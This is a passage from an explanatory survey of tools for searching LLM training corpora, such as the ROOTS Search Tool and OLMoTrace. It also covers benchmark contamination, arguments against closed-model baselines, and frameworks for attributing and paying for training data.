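An exact search for the full phrase returned academic papers about this bias. In a more informative search for just "Two Muslims", many of the passages from OSCAR mentioned violence or terrorism, while those from Wikipedia, academic papers and the websites that participants had chosen were more varied. The contrast supports Rogers's argument that the choice of sources matters. But Piktus and colleagues gave no counts and did not run the same search for other religious groups, so the size of the difference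 is unknown.

### XNLI and benchmark contamination

The most consequential finding came from William Held, who was not on the team. Before the paper appeared, he reported on Twitter that he had used the tool and concluded that nobody should evaluate BLOOM on XNLI. This benchmark tests, in many languages, whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Held's finding gave other researchers a reason to discount BLOOM's XNLI scores that they would not have had if the corpus had been closed.

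Finding test questions in the training data doesn't by itself show that they raised a model's score. *Lost in Inference* (2024) measures how much of each test question consists of eight-token sequences that also occur in the training data. It then compares a model's score on the full test with its score on the clean questions. For MNLI, an English benchmark of the same kind, much of the test overlapped with the training data, but this didn't affect performance.

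A search can also miss some effects of contamination. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) describes controlled tests of BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned version of BLOOM, on a translation benchmark. A contaminated model did moderately well even on language pairs that were not in its training data, mainly because it had memorized the sentences in the target language. A researcher who searched only for the exact sentence pairs would have wrongly considered those tests clean.

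Held advised the cautious approach of avoiding contaminated benchmarks, but this has become difficult with XNLI. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) compiles earlier results in which XNLI was contaminated for seven of ten later models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2.

### The C4 index, GAIA Search and the tool's present state

Jesse Dodge and colleagues had already studied another training corpus, C4, and put a searchable index of it online in 2021. In February 2023, Piktus and colleagues complained that the C4 search page lacked documentation, and called their own tool the first principled effort of its kind. In the version of their paper published that July, they credited Dodge's team and made the narrower, more accurate claim that their tool was the first to offer both fuzzy and exact search of an existing model's training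 corpus. ROOTS also covers many languages and is nearly twice the size of the English C4 data.

Aleksandra Piktus then worked on a broader search engine with a largely different team, without Rogers. *GAIA Search* (Piktus, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) describes an index of ROOTS, C4, the Pile and the English image captions from LAION, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The index held 5.8 billion snippets of up to 256 words, took up 5.55 terabytes, and ranked results with BM25. Users could compare how the four corpora treated the same subject, but they could not run an exact search.

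The GAIA team published its code and tutorials so others could build similar tools. It also acknowledged a weakness in its approach, that the tool arrived after developers had trained models on the data. The same was true of the ROOTS tool, so a discovery such as the missing paragraphs came too late to improve BLOOM. Piktus and colleagues wanted future projects to build search tools before releasing a dataset, while its creators could still correct it.

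They also warned that whoever builds such a tool has to pay for hosting it, and the ROOTS Search Tool did not last. During an early outage, the user alex-gptzero wrote in *Tool giving 500 errors* that they would gladly have hosted it themselves, but it was too costly. BigScience restored the service, but the tool's page, BigScience's *roots-search*, later showed it as paused, and another user asked whether it was "down for good". In 2026 the page shows a runtime error, and nobody has changed the code for about three years. The code is still public, but reviving the tool would require access to the whole corpus and several terabytes of storage.

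## Closed models and the tracing of output to its sources (2023 to 2026)

While the ROOTS Search Tool was online, Rogers cited it as a reason to study BLOOM instead of a commercial model. *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (2023) appeared a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 with almost no technical detail. In it, Rogers proposed that reviewers of research papers should not require comparisons with any model that is not "open and reasonably reproducible".

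Rogers calls a model "open" if people can download it, run it offline and pass it on, and if its developer documents the training data for each version. A model is reasonably reproducible if its makers have published enough for others with the computing power to rebuild it. She counts BLOOM as reproducible in theory, although rebuilding it would take a supercomputer. This is generous, because an outsider would need BigScience's permission to get all of ROOTS.

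### Why a closed model is a poor yardstick

Suppose a team's new method scores lower than GPT-4 on a test. GPT-4 may have a better design, more parameters or more suitable training data, or its training data may have included the test questions. Without documentation the team cannot tell which, so it learns little about its method from the comparison. Rogers accepts that GPT-4's score is still useful as proof that some combination of current methods and data can reach that level.

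Testing closed models can also spoil benchmarks, because the company that runs a model may train the next version on the questions researchers send it. Even one careless researcher can spoil a benchmark for everyone else this way. In March 2023, OpenAI stopped training by default on data sent through its API, but by then researchers had been submitting benchmark questions for almost three years.

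Research on bias has a similar problem. If someone publishes an example of a harmful output, the company can block that output and leave the training data unchanged. Rogers still wanted independent scrutiny of commercial systems, but she recommended studying questions that a company cannot settle with a quick patch, such as whether people trust a chatbot's answers too readily.

Rogers also answers several objections. She sees researchers' decade of tolerating uninspected training data as a debt they should stop adding to. If a closed model is clearly better at a task, she says, authors can claim only an improvement over the best open system.

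Another suggestion was to test closed models on examples too strange to have been in the training data. ChatGPT had become famous for explaining, in the style of the King James Bible, how to remove a peanut butter sandwich from a VCR. Rogers replied that nobody could say which part of this was new to the model. When she tried to reproduce the answer and typed "CVR" instead of "VCR", ChatGPT gave generic advice about wiping something sticky off an electrical device, and repeated it after she corrected the letters. Later models would probably handle the typo better, but users of a closed model still cannot check what was in its training data.

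### Claims of new abilities

Rogers and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face applied the same reasoning to "emergent" abilities in their 2023 paper *Position*. They found that researchers used the term in several incompatible ways. Under one definition, an ability is emergent if the model had no training data for it. Proving this requires showing that nothing in the training corpus could have been the basis for the output, which outsiders cannot do when the corpus is secret.

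Newly written test questions are of limited help because they can closely resemble old ones. Rogers and Luccioni cite an earlier finding that about 30% of the test questions in three question-answering benchmarks had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training data, which is tiny compared with a language model's corpus. They add that an open corpus would not be enough either, since nobody had a method for relating the amount and kind of evidence in a corpus to a particular output.

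Their argument concerns the source of a model's abilities, and a model can be very capable whatever that source is. The argument is also weaker when a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before, because the model cannot have copied the solution, though it may have learned every technique it used from its corpus.

### Which research a closed model can support

ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main NLP conferences, now gives reviewers a milder version of this advice. They may ask for a comparison with a closed model only if it bears directly on the paper's claims. Rogers was one of ACL Rolling Review's editors-in-chief in 2024 and 2025, according to her slides for a 2025 talk, but she did not necessarily write the instruction.

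Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) give the most systematic treatment in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, sorting research by its goal. They consider a closed model sufficient for showing that something is possible, or for generating solutions that people can verify. They consider it sufficient only in principle for measuring or comparing models, because of three obstacles.

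Companies change and retire their closed models. In 2023, scores on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60% when OpenAI replaced its March versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones in June. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available. Commercial products also surround the model with hidden instructions, filters and tools, so a correct sum may come from a calculator. A fully closed product returns only text, but someone testing a model on medical diagnosis would want the probabilities it assigns to different answers. Asking the model to state them in words is not a reliable substitute.

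Michaelov and colleagues conclude that researchers can measure and compare models reliably if they can download the parameters. Rogers's rule is stricter because it also requires documented training data, which helps researchers check for contamination. A downloaded model stays the same and runs without hidden tools, but researchers can't simply read from its parameters which test questions were in its training corpus.

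### The attribution problem

Rogers had already written about a different consequence of closed corpora in *The Attribution Problem with Generative AI* (2022). Rogers argued that a model's users cannot honestly claim full credit for the text it gives them, because they get it without its sources. Defenders of AI companies had argued that a model draws on other people's work much as a person does when searching for inspiration. Rogers replied that a search engine shows where each result comes from, and that people usually remember the sources that matter and know when others expect them to give credit.

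She distinguishes this from originality. If she wrote a post and later found that someone had published identical text, the post would still be her own work. If GPT-3 had generated the same words for her, she could say only that she agreed with them.

An obvious remedy is to add references to the most similar training texts. Rogers tried this on a short passage about how language models work, which she assembled from sentences in three research papers. The passage looks like something a writing assistant composed until the links make it plain that the sentences are other people's. She admits that the example is exaggerated, but it shows why a company selling a writing assistant might not want to provide references.

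Rogers noted that she had seen no study of a very large model that took all its training data into account. She thanked Piktus and Akiki, among others, for comments, and the two published the ROOTS Search Tool three months later.

### OLMoTrace

Users of the ROOTS tool had to decide what to search for. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a model's whole response and automatically finds matching passages in the training data. It works with OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and covers all their training data, including the examples used to turn the models into chatbots. For the largest model, that is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Jesse Dodge, who had earlier put the C4 index online, is the paper's last author.

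OLMoTrace relies on infini-gram, a search engine that Liu and others published in 2024. Like exact search on ROOTS, infini-gram uses a suffix array, but it sorts tokens instead of characters and keeps its index, which is too large for a computer's memory, on fast disks.

For each position in the response, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of tokens that starts there and also occurs in the corpus. This takes a single search, rather than separate searches for one token, then two, then three. In the earlier example of the sorted suffixes of "banana", a search for "bat" fails, but it ends where "bat" would belong, between "banana" and "na". The longest match must be with one of these neighbours. "Bat" shares its first two letters with "banana" and none with "na", so the longest match is "ba". OLMoTrace runs these searches for all positions at once, then discards any match that lies inside a longer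 one. It also discards matches that run across the end of a sentence or begin or end in the middle of a word.

Many of the remaining matches are stock phrases. To find the distinctive ones, OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products. Three tokens that each make up one in 1,000 tokens of the corpus have a product of one in a billion. Five tokens that each make up one in 50 have a product of about one in 310 million, so the shorter phrase ranks higher because its tokens are rarer. OLMoTrace keeps as many matches as 5% of the number of tokens in the response, or 23 for a response of 458 tokens, the average in the team's tests.

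OLMoTrace then retrieves up to ten documents for each match, merges overlapping results, and ranks the documents with BM25, using the prompt and response together as the query. Finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and OLMoTrace traced the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. In another, OLMo solved a problem from a mathematics competition, and a line of its calculation appeared word for word in the training data. The documents are not always so relevant. In an early version, a human expert rated the relevance of the top-ranked document at an average of 1.90 on a scale from 0 to 3, and that of the top five at an average of 1.43.

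Small changes to a text can also hide its source. *The Attribution Problem with Generative AI* asks readers whether they would change some variable names in a piece of code and pass it off as their own. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, when variables were renamed, OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each new name breaks a long match into short ones that many other documents share.

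### Matching and influence

Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output and is not evidence that the output is true. To say that a document caused an output is to say that the model would have responded differently if the developer had left the document out of the training corpus. If a corpus has a thousand copies of a proverb, every copy matches an output that quotes it, but removing one would probably change nothing. A document can also affect a response without having any wording in common with it.

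Measuring each document's effect by retraining a large model without it is infeasible. Influence functions instead estimate the effect from gradients, which measure how small changes in the parameters would alter the model's errors. Liu and colleagues consider even this to require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

Checking such estimates is also hard. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test in which researchers train an existing model further on a set of abstracts, identify the facts it gets right only afterwards, and see whether an attribution method can find the abstracts that state them. The test rewards a method for finding abstracts that state a fact, and it is easier to establish which abstracts do that than which ones the model learned the fact from.

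### A framework for negotiating attribution

Rogers returned to the subject as the last of four authors on *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel et al., 2026), presented in June 2026. They argue that no single technique can solve the problem of attribution because people want different things from it. A novelist may want payment, while an academic may be happy to give text away if it is cited.

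The framework has five parties. Creators and readers are primary because they produce and use the work, while publishers, platforms such as Reddit, and AI companies are intermediaries. For each use of a model, the relevant parties identify themselves, negotiate what attribution should achieve, and then agree on how to implement it. Wührl and colleagues expect much of this to happen indirectly, through lawsuits and legislation.

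The parties can choose among three criteria, or combine them:

| Credit is due if | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| the output resembles the work | People can see the resemblance for themselves | It does not show that the model used the work |
| the work influenced the model | It reflects what the model learned | It is very expensive, and the results may be hard to interpret |
| the developer used the work at all | It is cheap and simple | The developer has to disclose its data |

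Paying by influence is also difficult because a work's value depends on what else is in the corpus. One proposal uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Suppose a model scores 50 on a writing test without either of two fiction collections, 60 with either one, and 62 with both. The first collection added contributes 10 points and the second contributes 2. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so each collection is worth 6. Ten collections have 1,024 possible combinations, and an exact calculation would require training a model on each.

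When many sources qualify, Wührl and colleagues would credit only fairly rare elements, and prefer the oldest source so that nobody gains by republishing other people's work. They would also give more weight to a source whose context resembles the output, and choose at random if too many candidates remain. Identifying the oldest source requires reliable dates, which could be a problem for ROOTS, whose records are patchy.

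Their main example is a writing assistant. Every author in the training corpus appears on a public list and receives a share of a licence fee. If a user asks for a plot and the model proposes one that closely resembles the unusual story arc of a published novel, the user sees an alert with a link to the novelist's profile, and the novelist receives a very small payment. The novelist receives a larger payment if the user copies the text or presses a button to accept the idea. Grammar corrections trigger no alert or payment. The service keeps a log so that the novelist can see what people used and users can prove which parts of a text are their own.

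Wührl and colleagues call this a "moonshot" because it depends on software that can recognise similar plots and characters across an entire corpus. Even better software wouldn't stop a user from reading the suggestion, declining it, and writing the same plot in other words.

As evidence that real negotiations follow this pattern, they cite a deal between ProRata, which runs an AI "answer engine", and an organisation representing 99% of the Danish news industry. Publishers control which articles ProRata uses, and the company promises on its website to give content partners half of its revenue. This evidence is weak, because almost any licensing contract names its parties, purpose and method. The deal also avoids the hardest problem, tracing output to a training corpus, because ProRata's system retrieves articles when a user asks a question, bases its answer on them and can link to them directly.

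Retrieval also has weaknesses. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences, cites a study in which leading models with web search gave no attribution in over 30% of responses. Wührl and colleagues add that the answers can misrepresent the sources they link to, and that readers satisfied with an answer may never visit the source.

Most research measures similarity only in general terms, although programmers may care about copied algorithms and novelists about copied plots. It is unclear whether a retrieved article deserves less credit if the model had already learned its contents. Readers are the largest group and the hardest to organise, so they may have no one to represent them in negotiations. Wührl and colleagues also concede that agreements may reflect the parties' power more than their interests.

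### Disclosure in 2026

All three criteria work best when developers disclose their training data, but Wührl and colleagues report that commercial services still do not. Michaelov and colleagues attribute the secrecy to competition. Legal risk is another plausible motive, since authors could use a published corpus to see whether they had grounds to sue.

In public, AI companies mostly defend their use of the data, arguing that American law permits it as "fair use". Whether that doctrine covers training is still in dispute. German courts have ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics but in favour of LAION over web scraping. In the lyrics case, OpenAI argued unsuccessfully that users were responsible for any infringement their prompts caused. Microsoft's terms for Copilot likewise make the user responsible for copyright infringement, although the company offers to cover its business customers'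 legal fees.

The EU's AI Act includes a provision on copyright, and publishers and platforms have made at least 26 licensing deals with AI companies, often without asking the writers. Writers outside these deals can give a model the opening of a passage and see whether it supplies the rest. A correct continuation suggests that the model has memorized the text, though it may have learned it from quotations elsewhere. A wrong continuation is weak evidence that the text was not in the training data, because models do not memorize most of what they are trained on.
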